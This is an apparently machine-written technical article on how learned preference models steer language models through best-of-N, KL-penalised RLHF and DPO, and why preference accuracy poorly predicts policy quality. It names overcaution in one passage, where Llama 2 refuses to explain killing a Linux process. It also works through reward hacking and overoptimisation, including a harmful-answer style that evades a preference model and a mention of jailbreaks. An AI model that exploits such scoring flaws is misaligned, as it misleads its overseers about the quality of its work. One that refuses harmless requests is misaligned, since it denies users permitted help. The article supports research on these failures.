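# When optimising against a learned preference model yields a good generating policy

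## How does a preference model guide generation from a base model?

Given a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, a large language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its parameters determine how probable each possible response is. Training on a large body of text makes the model fluent, but that text contains poor answers along with good ones, and a fluent response can still be unhelpful, false or offensive. Nobody has a formula for a good response, but people can usually tell which of two responses they prefer. Developers therefore collect such comparisons, use them to fit a second model that scores any response, and use the scores to steer the language model.

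Most papers call the preference model a reward model. The base model is the language model from which generation starts, with or without earlier fine-tuning on example answers, and papers call it the reference policy. A policy is a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. The base model is one policy, and steering or training it yields another. The true reward is the quality that the comparisons are meant to express. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats it as an unknown function of prompt and response, and defines the goal as a high expected value of that function under the policy. The optimiser has no access to the true reward, so it uses the preference model's scores instead. Most of the difficulties of the subject come from this substitution.

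Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a model to predict which of two texts a person prefers, then fine-tunes the language model to score highly under that model, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) summarises the method this way. Bradley and Terry published the statistical model behind the scores in 1952. Christiano and colleagues brought learning from human comparisons into deep reinforcement learning in 2017, and Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to pretrained language models in 2019, using the recipe above. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides RLHF into four stages: supervised fine-tuning, collecting preferences, fitting the preference model, and reinforcement learning against its scores.

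### From comparisons to scores

To collect comparisons, developers typically sample two responses to the same prompt and ask a labeller which is better. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert describes interfaces that allow ties and others that force a choice, such as the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude. Almost all developers then reduce the labeller's answer to a winner and a loser.

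The Bradley-Terry model links these outcomes to scores. Write r(a) for the score of response a to a given prompt. Then

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))),

where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88.

The rest of this section uses one example. Suppose the base model can write only three responses to a prompt, R0, R1 and R2, with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the preference model scores them 0, 1 and 2. The base model therefore usually writes the lowest-scoring response and rarely writes the highest-scoring one.

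Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood: they look for the parameters under which the recorded outcomes are jointly most probable. This amounts to minimising the average, over all recorded pairs, of

−log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)).

If 73 of 100 labellers prefer R1 to R0, the likelihood is highest when the gap between the two scores is log(73/27), or about 1. If 88 of 100 prefer R2 to R0, the best gap is about 2. The amount of disagreement among labellers therefore sets the size of the gap. If the labellers are unanimous, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap widens, so no finite gap is best. Labellers often disagree, however. Korbak and colleagues cite agreement rates of 68% and 72% in two well-known projects.

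Real systems use one network to score all responses instead of fitting a separate number for each. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the common design, in which developers take a fine-tuned language model and add a layer on top that outputs a single number. The network can score responses that no labeller has compared, and how well it does so depends on what it learned from the pairs in its training data.

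The formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to all three scores in the example would leave every predicted preference unchanged, so a score of 2 means nothing on its own. The model also makes a strong assumption about people's preferences. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, point out that if A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, Bradley-Terry requires A to beat C with probability of about 0.78. Real preferences may not follow this rule. According to Lambert, they drift during and after labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be cyclic when the material is complex, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A preference model fitted to such data still returns one number per response, and the optimiser uses that number without correcting for these problems.

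### Judging responses and producing them

A preference model can serve as a classifier that picks whichever of two responses it scores higher. The standard measure of success is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the labellers (or the true reward). If R2 is the best of three responses and R0 the worst, any preference model that scores R2 above R1 and R1 above R0 has perfect accuracy on the three possible pairs, regardless of the gaps between its scores.

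A preference model that sorts held-out pairs correctly can still guide generation poorly. In generation, nobody supplies a pair to compare, and the model's scores determine which responses get produced. Razin and colleagues note that developers often estimate accuracy on benchmark pairs, whereas during reinforcement learning the preference model scores only what the current policy writes. The benchmark pairs are off-policy (taken from elsewhere) and the training samples are on-policy, so accuracy on one set can be misleading about the other. Lambert describes a related mismatch, in which developers train the preference model to classify preferences but want to get a good policy from it.

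### Picking the best of N samples

The simplest way to guide a base model is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It draws N independent responses from the base model, scores them with the preference model and returns the one with the highest score. This procedure defines a new policy. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that, when different responses have distinct scores, the probability of returning y is the probability that all N draws score no higher than y, minus the probability that all N score strictly lower.

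With N = 4 in the example, the procedure returns R0 only when all four draws are R0, which has probability 0.70⁴, or 0.24. All four draws are R0 or R1 with probability 0.95⁴, or 0.81, so the probability of returning R1 is 0.81 minus 0.24, or 0.57. The remaining 0.19 is the probability that R2 is drawn at least once. Best-of-4 therefore returns R2, the best response, nearly four times as often as the base model does, but N must reach 14 before R2 is returned more than half the time.

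How far has the policy moved from the base model? The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a base model p,

KL(π ‖ p) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/p(y)),

with natural logarithms and a sum over all responses. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the base model rarely writes. For best-of-N, many papers computed this distance as log N − (N−1)/N. Beirami and colleagues proved that the expression is only an upper bound:

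KL(best-of-N ‖ base) ≤ log N − (N−1)/N.

For N = 4 the bound is 0.64, while the actual divergence in the example is 0.46. They differ because the same response can be drawn more than once. The bound is nearly exact when each possible response is so improbable that the N samples are almost surely all different, but it can be far too high when the base model has few likely responses. As N grows in the example, best-of-N returns R2 almost every time and the divergence levels off at log(1/0.05), about 3.0, while the bound keeps rising. Beirami and colleagues found that the bound also overstated the divergence for Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, even at N of about 20, on prompts such as a request for the capital of France.

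For long, varied responses the formula is still useful, and it shows that best-of-N moves away from the base model slowly as N grows. A thousand samples correspond to a distance of at most 5.9, and sixty thousand to about 10. The drawback is computation, since every answer requires generating and scoring N samples.

### Training the policy with a penalty on distance

Reinforcement learning does the extra computation during training instead. The policy starts as a copy of the base model and generates responses, the preference model scores them, and training shifts probability towards those that scored well. If training maximised only the score, the best possible policy would always give the top-scoring response, which is R2 in the example. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and stress that it would occur even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly. They argue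 that it would still be undesirable, because a language model should offer a range of responses. An imperfect preference model is a second reason for caution, because its scores are most reliable for responses similar to those it was trained on.

The standard objective therefore subtracts a charge for distance:

J(π) = (expected score under π) − β · KL(π ‖ p).

The number β sets the price. A large β keeps the policy near the base model, and a small one lets the scores dominate.

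This objective has an exact solution. Written out for a single prompt, it is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/p(y)).

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (p(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ].

The terms p(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not sum to one, so let Z be their sum and define a proper distribution

q(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting q gives

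J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ q).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals q, so q is the unique best policy. Each probability under q is the base probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the total is one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof, which it traces to older work on control as probabilistic inference.

At β = 1 the multipliers for R0, R1 and R2 are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the base probabilities by these gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, and dividing by their sum, 1.75, gives the optimum of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. Halving the penalty weight β to 0.5 squares the multipliers to 1, 7.39 and 54.6, and the optimum becomes 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that when the penalty is weak, even a small gap in scores can shift a lot of probability, so errors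 that look minor while fitting the preference model can grow during optimisation. Best-of-N behaves differently because it uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, where the base model is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and q is the posterior. On this reading, the penalty turns the search for one best response into an update of the whole distribution. The reading also separates two ways to fail. The target q may be wrong because the scores are wrong, or training may never reach q.

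The optimum still depends heavily on the base model's probabilities. At β = 1, the worst response, R0, remains the most probable by a small margin. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, state the condition for a pair of responses. The preferred one becomes more probable only if log(p(preferred)/p(other)) + (score gap)/β > 0, where p is the probability under the base model. For R1 against R0, the first term is log(0.25/0.70), or −1.03. The score gap of 1 is slightly too small to offset this at β = 1, but at β = 0.5 the second term is 2, so R1 becomes more probable than R0.

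Sampling directly from q is hard because Z is a sum over every possible response, and for real text there are too many to enumerate. Developers therefore train the policy π to approximate q. They commonly use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps. The reward for each sampled response y is r(y) − β log(π(y)/p(y)).

### Direct preference optimisation

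Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the separate preference model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), runs the closed-form solution backwards. Taking logarithms of the formula for q and solving for the score gives

r(y) = β log(q(y)/p(y)) + β log Z.

So one can read the scores off the optimal policy, up to the term β log Z, which is the same for every response to a prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores, and in a difference that term cancels:

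P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid( β log(q(a)/p(a)) − β log(q(b)/p(b)) ).

The intractable Z has gone. What remains expresses the labellers' preferences through two quantities that a language model can compute, its own probability for a response and the base model's. DPO replaces q with a trainable policy π and fits it to the recorded pairs by maximum likelihood, minimising the average of

−log sigmoid( β log(π(winner)/p(winner)) − β log(π(loser)/p(loser)) ).

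This is the loss for fitting a preference model, with β log(π(y)/p(y)) in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward. In the example, at β = 1, the optimum raises the probability of R1 from 0.25 to 0.39, a log-ratio of 0.44, and lowers that of R0 from 0.70 to 0.40, a log-ratio of −0.56. The log-ratios differ by 1, which equals the original gap in scores, as the algebra predicts.

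Each training step raises the probability of a winner relative to its loser, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks in the wrong order. At the start, the policy equals the base model, so every implicit reward is zero and all pairs have equal weight. Rafailov and colleagues report that training without these weights could make the language model degenerate.

DPO and penalised reinforcement learning therefore aim at the same policy, provided that Bradley-Terry holds, the policy network can represent q, and the comparisons determine the scores. With a finite set of pairs, they can produce different policies. DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, and Zhang and Ranganath show that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a policy that people prefer more often, because an update can improve the ranking of two recorded responses while moving probability towards a bad response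 that is missing from the data.

Yang and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the two methods pursue different objectives whenever the penalised optimum favours a dispreferred response. This is hard to reconcile with the derivation, because the identity for P(a preferred to b) holds whichever response the optimum favours. For example, with R0 and R1 at β = 1, the optimum favours R0 and the implicit reward still recovers the correct gap. Yang and colleagues do usefully show that a policy with a low DPO loss can still write the worse response more often than the better one, but so can the penalised optimum.

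### What it means for the policy to perform well

The most direct measure of a policy is the expected true reward of its responses. When the true reward is unknown, experimenters often use the win rate, the probability that a response from the policy is preferred to one from a comparison model. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, given only preference data, the only evaluations that respect both what people prefer and how often the policy writes each response are forms of win rate. Expected reward is a special case because, if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the policy's expected reward minus the comparison model's is a win rate on the log-odds scale.

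Beirami and colleagues use a simple win rate in which the response with the higher score wins and a tie counts as half a win. They show that the win rate of best-of-N against its base model cannot exceed N/(N+1). If N+1 responses are drawn from the base model, with N given to best-of-N and the last kept as the opponent, the best response is among the N with probability N/(N+1), and ties only lower the win rate. For best-of-4 the cap is 0.80. In the example the actual rate is 0.74, because best-of-4 and the base model often produce the same response.

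The table compares the policies, including the penalised optimum at β = 0.76, which is as far from the base model as best-of-4 is.

| Policy | R0 | R1 | R2 | Expected score | KL from base | Win rate against base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
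| Optimum, β = 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 1.11 | 0.84 |

At equal distance, best-of-4 has the higher win rate and the penalised optimum has the higher expected score. The optimum writes R2 more often, which raises its expected score, but in this win rate a narrow win over the base model counts as much as a wide one. Which policy is better therefore depends on the measure used, even when the preference model is faultless.

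Theorems usually concern regret, the amount by which the policy's true reward, or its win rate, falls short of that of a chosen better policy. Regret depends on which policy is chosen for the comparison. If the scores in the example are the true reward, the optimum at β = 1 has a regret of 1.19 against a policy that always writes R2, but only 0.57 against the optimum at β = 0.5.

For real tasks, someone or something has to judge the policy's output. In one paper, Rafailov and colleagues used an existing classifier as the true reward for film-review sentiment, so that they could compute it exactly. For summaries and dialogue, they asked GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, to choose between each policy's output and a reference answer, and they checked some of its verdicts against people's. When summaries were compared directly, people preferred DPO to PPO 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO 47%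 of the time under one prompt and 54% under another that also asked about conciseness, so changing the prompt changed which method won. Task benchmarks, such as the share of mathematics problems solved or software tests passed, don't need such a judge, but they exist only where an answer can be checked, and they may miss much of what the labellers cared about.

Human judgement is also too expensive for experiments that need thousands of measurements of small differences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by using a strong preference model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller preference models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised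 against the smaller models, by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning, and measured the gold score at each stage. This design is useful because the gold model can score any response, including kinds that no labeller ever saw.

Gao and colleagues' design makes the problem simpler than it is with human labellers. Their gold model always labelled the response it scored higher as the preferred one, whereas human labellers contradict one another. It also shared the GPT-3 architecture with the models being tested. The gold model was itself a preference model that imitated human judgements, so people may still dislike the responses of a policy that it scores highly.

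## Why can a model that classifies preferences well steer generation badly?

*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) calls the gap between classifying preferences and guiding a policy "objective mismatch". The term comes from model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions and uses those predictions to choose what to do. Training makes the predictions accurate on average, but the agent needs predictions that lead to good choices.

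Lambert and Calandra say that engineers using RLHF usually treat a rising score as a sign that the policy is improving, and assume that a model trained as a classifier is suitable to maximise. The classifier is often mediocre, since they put the best accuracy on held-out pairs at 60–75% in practice. They trace several familiar faults to the mismatch between how the model is trained and how it is used, such as long-winded answers and the refusal by Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. Their position paper contains no experiments, but it describes where better accuracy may fail to produce a better policy and calls for measurements of that relationship, which later papers supplied.

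### A rare flaw that the preference model overrates

Pairwise accuracy is an average over a fixed distribution of pairs. Optimisation moves the policy towards responses with high scores, which changes the distribution of responses the preference model scores. A response can score highly because it is good or because the model overrates it, so overrated responses are more common among the top scorers than among ordinary samples. An error too rare to noticeably lower the average accuracy can therefore have a large effect on what the policy writes.

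Suppose the base model gives a flawed response to some prompt with probability 0.001. Its other responses are all equally good and get the same score, but the preference model scores the flawed one above them. Two independent samples contain exactly one flawed response with probability 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.2%. The preference model misranks only these pairs, so its accuracy on pairs sampled from the base model is about 99.8%, counting ties between equally good responses as correct.

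Best-of-N returns the flawed response whenever it appears among the N samples. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999ᴺ, which is 1% at N = 10, 9.5% at N = 100 and 63% at N = 1,000. The KL-penalised optimum has the same weakness. It weights responses by exp(score/β), so a score gap of 7β multiplies the flawed response's relative weight by e⁷, or about 1,100. This raises its weight from 0.001 to 1.10, compared with 0.999 for all the sound responses together, and the policy returns it about 52% of the time. The figure is 13% for a gap of 5β and 96% for a gap of 10β.

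The 99.8% accuracy in this example depends on ties, because the preference model gets every pair with a real difference in quality wrong. A small change to the example removes almost all the ties and keeps accuracy at about 99.8%. Let the quality of the sound responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the preference model score each of them at exactly its quality. The flawed response has a quality of −10 and a score of 5. The best-of-N policies then behave as follows.

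| N | Chance of returning the flawed response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 0.1% | −0.01 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.42 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −5.1 |

A developer who tested this preference model at N = 10 would see a large improvement and no sign of a problem. The correlation between score and true reward, which is 0.89 over base-model samples, wouldn't reveal one either. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) defines reward hacking as a case where the score correlates positively with true reward under the base policy, but optimising the score produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy had. Best-of-1,000 meets both conditions here.

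A preference model may overrate the flaw because labellers hardly ever saw it. A thousand comparisons between base-model samples contain two flawed responses on average, and have about a one in seven chance of containing none. The score of the flawed response then depends on how the network extrapolates from other responses. Alternatively, the preference model may have learned a feature that merely accompanied quality in its training data. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the score into true acceptability and a spurious part, and shows that optimisation raises the probability of responses that are strong in either. If the two parts are correlated in the training data but not in deployment, optimising a score that looked predictive can lower the share of acceptable responses.

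### Errors count for more among high scores

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much an error affects the policy's true reward at each score level. It scales the true reward so that the base model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and considers preference models whose scores have the same even spread but may be attached to the wrong responses. At a given β, all such models move the policy equally far from the base model, because the KL divergence depends only on how the scores are distributed. The policy's expected true reward is the average true reward of the base model's responses, with a response scored u weighted by exp(u/β). At β = 0.1, a response scored 1 therefore has about 150 times the weight of one scored 0.5.

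Their formula can distinguish between preference models that have the same accuracy. Suppose one model ranks the worse half of responses correctly but reverses the order of the better half, while a second ranks the better half correctly and reverses the worse half. Each misranks only the pairs in which both responses are in its reversed half. These make up a quarter of all pairs, so both models have an accuracy of 75%. At β = 0.1, the policies guided by these models both have a KL divergence of 1.3 from the base model. The first policy has an expected true reward of 0.60, compared with 0.50 for the base model. The second reaches 0.90, nearly the same as with perfect scores.

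Zhang and colleagues conclude that ranking the top responses correctly is enough, and calculate that getting the top 10% right brings the win rate close to the best attainable at moderate distances. This condition is demanding because, in their setting, a preference model that places the best tenth correctly cannot give a poor response one of its top scores. The preference model in the rare-flaw example ranks all the sound responses perfectly but still fails the condition.

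Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea in training, using rubrics (weighted lists of criteria that a language model checks) in place of a fitted preference model. They refined some rubrics by asking what distinguished two responses from a strong model, and others by using two responses from a weaker one. Policies trained on rubrics refined with the strong model's responses won 36.8% of comparisons against a fixed opponent on general prompts, compared with 33.5% for policies trained on the other rubrics. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is small, and GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results.

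Real preference models may well be weakest where accuracy matters most. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues that a preference model predicted human choices less reliably on pairs it gave higher scores.

A flaw need not be a single freak response to have this effect. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers questions with checkable answers, where the scores of correct and wrong answers follow two normal distributions. If correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more, best-of-N first improves with N and then gets worse. The turning point lies roughly at

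N* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher than wrong ones on average, and the standard deviation of their scores is 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, a correct answer outscores a wrong one 71% of the time and N* is about 7. If it is 1.25, accuracy rises only to 73%, but N* rises to about 3,000. The formula for N* is only a leading-order approximation, but it shows how two preference models with nearly equal accuracy can tolerate very different amounts of optimisation.

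### What a low error guarantees

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, treat the problem in general terms. They say that a preference model has an error-regret mismatch when its error is low on the data distribution and yet it produces a policy with large regret. Lukas Fluri, in a post of the same title, sets out the definitions and theorems. Let D be the distribution of responses on which the preference model is trained, r the true reward and r̂ the preference model's score. The error is

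E_D[ |r̂ − r| ] / (range of r),

where the range is the difference between the highest and lowest true reward. Regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. The distribution D is safe for an error ε and a regret limit L if every preference model with error at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L. A single exception makes D unsafe.

The encouraging theorem covers any D that gives every possible response some probability. For each regret limit, some ε is small enough to make D safe. In the proof, a response y contributes D(y) times its own error to the average, so if the average error is at most ε, the error on y is at most ε/D(y). Once ε is small enough, every score must be close to the true reward, so the response with the top score must be nearly the best one.

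Suppose that in the first version of the rare-flaw example, the sound responses have a true reward of 1 and the flawed one has 0. To rank the flawed response first, the preference model must overrate it by at least 1, which adds at least 0.001 to the average error. Underrating all the sound responses instead would add far more. An average error below 0.001 therefore rules out this failure.

The average error ε must be very small to guarantee a good policy. Fluri and colleagues prove that a bound on ε proportional to the probability of the rarest response under D is sufficient, and that this bound cannot be loosened by more than a factor of √2. A language model's response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.1, has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and nobody can train a preference model to an average error of that order.

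The discouraging theorem fixes ε first. If some policy has regret of at least L and D gives that policy's responses a total probability below ε, then D is unsafe. The proof constructs a preference model that agrees with the true reward everywhere except on those responses, which it scores just above all others. The average error stays below ε because D rarely includes those responses, but the bad policy is optimal under this model.

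Fluri illustrates the construction with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. The training data contain many harmful answers with low ratings, but a harmful answer can be written in countless styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. A preference model could overrate that style while barely increasing its training error. If at least 1/ε bad policies have no responses in common, no choice of data can prevent this problem. With 1,000 such styles, for example, at least one must make up no more than 0.1% of the data, however the developers collect it.

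### What the KL penalty changes

Fluri and colleagues prove a version of each theorem for optimisation with a penalty on distance from the base model. The encouraging theorem again requires D to cover every response and ε to be small enough, but it guarantees only that the trained policy will have lower regret than the base model, provided that the base model is not already the best policy under the penalised true reward. In the discouraging theorem, the preference model must overrate the bad responses by a larger margin to outweigh the penalty, so those responses must be rarer than before to keep the average error below ε.

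A third theorem covers RLHF as developers practise it, where the base model generates the response pairs, error is measured in predicted choice probabilities, and the penalty is the KL divergence. The data distribution is still unsafe if, for every prompt, the base model gives some bad response a low enough probability.

The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, even though it most heavily penalises moving towards responses that the base model rarely writes. As a flaw becomes rarer, the score gap needed to overcome the penalty grows slowly, while the evidence against the flaw disappears quickly. In the rare-flaw example, the optimal policy returns a flawed response with base probability p half the time when the score gap is about β log(1/p). That gap rises from 6.9β for p = 0.001 to 20.7β for p of one in a billion, while the share of base-model pairs that contain the flaw falls from 0.2% to two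 in a billion. The wider gap adds almost nothing to the measured error, because the error in a predicted choice probability can never exceed 1 on any pair.

These negative results all concern the worst case. They prove that a preference model with low error and a disastrous optimum exists, but do not estimate how likely training is to produce one. A neural network that has learned to give low scores to harmful answers in fifty languages may well do the same in a fifty-first. Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests, and leaves open how much of the error seen in practice these failures explain. He suggests that they may explain jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give answers it was trained to refuse), but the theorems do not test this.

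The theorems also assume that the policy reaches the exact optimum, but reinforcement learning only reinforces responses that it samples. In 100,000 samples from near the base model, a type of overrated response with probability 0.001 would appear about a hundred times. One with probability one in a billion would almost certainly never appear, unless training first made similar responses more common.

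### One decisive comparison

Fluri and colleagues allow any preference model within the error limit. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) study the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the one developers would fit. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model. The estimated weights then converge to the true ones at a rate of about √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons. The error is measured in a norm that weights each direction by how much the compared responses differed in it, so errors in directions where they differed little hardly count.

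Their counterexample has four responses and two features. Response A1 has both features, A2 has only the first, A3 has neither and A4 has only the second. The first feature has a true weight of −1 and the second a weight of 0.1, so the true rewards of A1 to A4 are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1, and A4 is best. Labellers compare A1 with A2 in n − 1 cases, which reveals the weight of the second feature. They compare A2 with A3 only once, which gives the only evidence about the first feature.

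With probability 0.27, the labeller in that one comparison picks A2, the worse response. The estimate then gives the first feature a positive weight. A greedy policy, which always writes the response with the highest estimated reward, therefore chooses A1 or A2 and loses at least 1 in true reward. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons n. The estimate still converges by their measure, because an error of 2 in the first weight contributes only 2/√n, or 0.02 after 10,000 comparisons.

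A pessimistic policy avoids this problem by scoring each response at the lowest reward implied by any weights statistically compatible with the data. Only one comparison has tested the feature that A1 and A2 depend on, so their pessimistic rewards are low. The estimate for A4 depends on n − 1 comparisons, so its pessimistic reward is only slightly lower than the estimate. The regret of the pessimistic policy falls in proportion to 1/√n. This guarantee requires the data to cover the features of a good response, but not those of every bad one.

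The counterexample is somewhat artificial because A2 and A3 are compared only once, however large n grows. If any fixed share of the comparisons were between them, the greedy policy would eventually choose correctly too. The construction is less artificial for language models, which have so many possible responses that labellers will have tested some of their features once or never. Zhu and colleagues say that their pessimistic algorithm may not be directly implementable for neural networks, but suggest that a penalty for moving away from the base model has part of the same effect.

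*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) supports that suggestion with a theorem. It also uses the estimated rewards without pessimism, but its policy is the KL-penalised optimum instead of the single top-scoring response. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this optimum can raise the probability of any response, however overrated, by at most a factor of exp(1/β). When the policy gathers new labels as it goes, its cumulative regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, provided the true preferences are among the candidates the estimator considers.

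This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' result, because their greedy policy has no penalty. The rare flaw can still do harm. Wu and colleagues' regret bound is proportional to exp(1/β), which at β = 1/7 is the same factor of 1,100 that took the flaw from 0.1% to 52%. They also measure regret on the penalised objective, so a policy can score well just because a strong penalty keeps the best attainable policy close to the base model.

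### Learned rewards that fail a fresh policy

Researchers met the same problem in games and simulated robots before it became a concern for chatbots. Developers usually trained a reward function and a policy together. Labellers compared clips of the policy's behaviour, and developers updated the reward function before training the policy further. A good final policy seemed to show that the reward function was good. In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues briefly reported, in half a page, a check of this for Atari games in which they froze the learned reward and trained a new policy on it.

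McKinney and colleagues focused on that test. They used synthetic labels drawn from a known true reward, so they could measure each policy's performance exactly. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they collected 2,000 comparisons per run and varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of labelling. More training improved the original policy, but fresh policies, trained from random initial parameters on the frozen learned reward, did worse as the original policy's training budget rose from 1 million to 8 million steps.

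McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that a well-trained policy fills the dataset with good behaviour, so the reward function learns to distinguish good runs from slightly better ones but gets little information about the clumsy movements a new policy starts with. A simpler grid world did not show the same effect. The hypothesis is also in tension with the advice from Zhang and colleagues to concentrate on excellent responses. Part of the difference is that a language model starts from a base model that already writes passable answers, whereas these robots started with random movements.

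The overrating was directly visible in a second grid world, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The original policies rarely entered the outer room, so the data barely constrained the scores there, and single reward networks sometimes wrongly gave parts of it high values. Some fresh policies trained on these rewards ended with almost no true reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks trained on resampled data, these false high values shrank and every fresh policy did at least as well as the original. The original policies performed about equally well with one network or five, so testing them alone would not have revealed the fault.

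## Does higher accuracy on preference pairs predict a better policy?

Developers usually choose among several preference models that rank 65–90% of benchmark pairs correctly, and they want to know whether the most accurate one will also give the best policy. Finding out requires optimising a policy against each preference model and then judging all the policies. This is expensive, so most experiments either compare only a few preference models or test them by best-of-N, which doesn't require training a policy.

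### The experiments of 2024

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built ten preference models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They varied the quality by reversing a different share of the labels in each model's training data. Each of the ten then served in turn as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. The prompts and response pairs came from RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for preference models. The base model was again Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the optimisers were best-of-N and PPO without a KL penalty. Their yardstick was the share of the possible improvement that survives when the optimiser uses an imperfect preference model:

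One measure of a guided policy's improvement is its gain in gold score over the base model, divided by the gain that a policy guided by the gold model achieves over the same base model.

The correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO, so accuracy accounts for about 57% of the variance with best-of-N and 41% with PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems to understate it for best-of-N, but they also found that preference models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

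They used a simple model of errors to investigate why. Suppose that the score is the true reward plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Accuracy then determines how well the preference model guides best-of-N. If ρ is the correlation between score and true reward, the integral that Wen and colleagues evaluated numerically reduces to

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

and best-of-N keeps a share ρ of the improvement that the true reward would have given with the same N. A preference model with 75% accuracy keeps 71% of the improvement, and one with 90% accuracy keeps 95%. The true reward never falls as N grows.

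The experiment did not always follow this pattern. The gold score hardly fell as N grew when the gold model was the one trained on unaltered labels. But when the gold model was the one trained with 15% of the labels reversed, the gold score fell under nearly all the other preference models, even at similar accuracies. Some of the errors were evidently not independent noise, and measuring accuracy did not reveal this.

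Even so, the design probably makes accuracy look like a better predictor of policy quality than it is. The ten models differ only in how many labels Wen and colleagues reversed, whereas commercial and open preference models differ in their data, size and architecture. The gold model is also one of the ten, so the experiment cannot detect a fault that they all share. If all ten overrate long answers, the experiment counts long answers as good.

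In the same year, Chen, Zhu and colleagues reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that the most accurate preference model was not the best one to train against. They used PPO to train T5 models, small language models from Google, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Each preference model scored relevance, factuality or completeness, and training them for different numbers of steps gave accuracies of 0.49–0.69 for relevance, 0.64–0.77 for factuality and 0.44–0.70 for completeness. On all three tasks and for all three sizes of T5, the best policies came from preference models of moderate accuracy.

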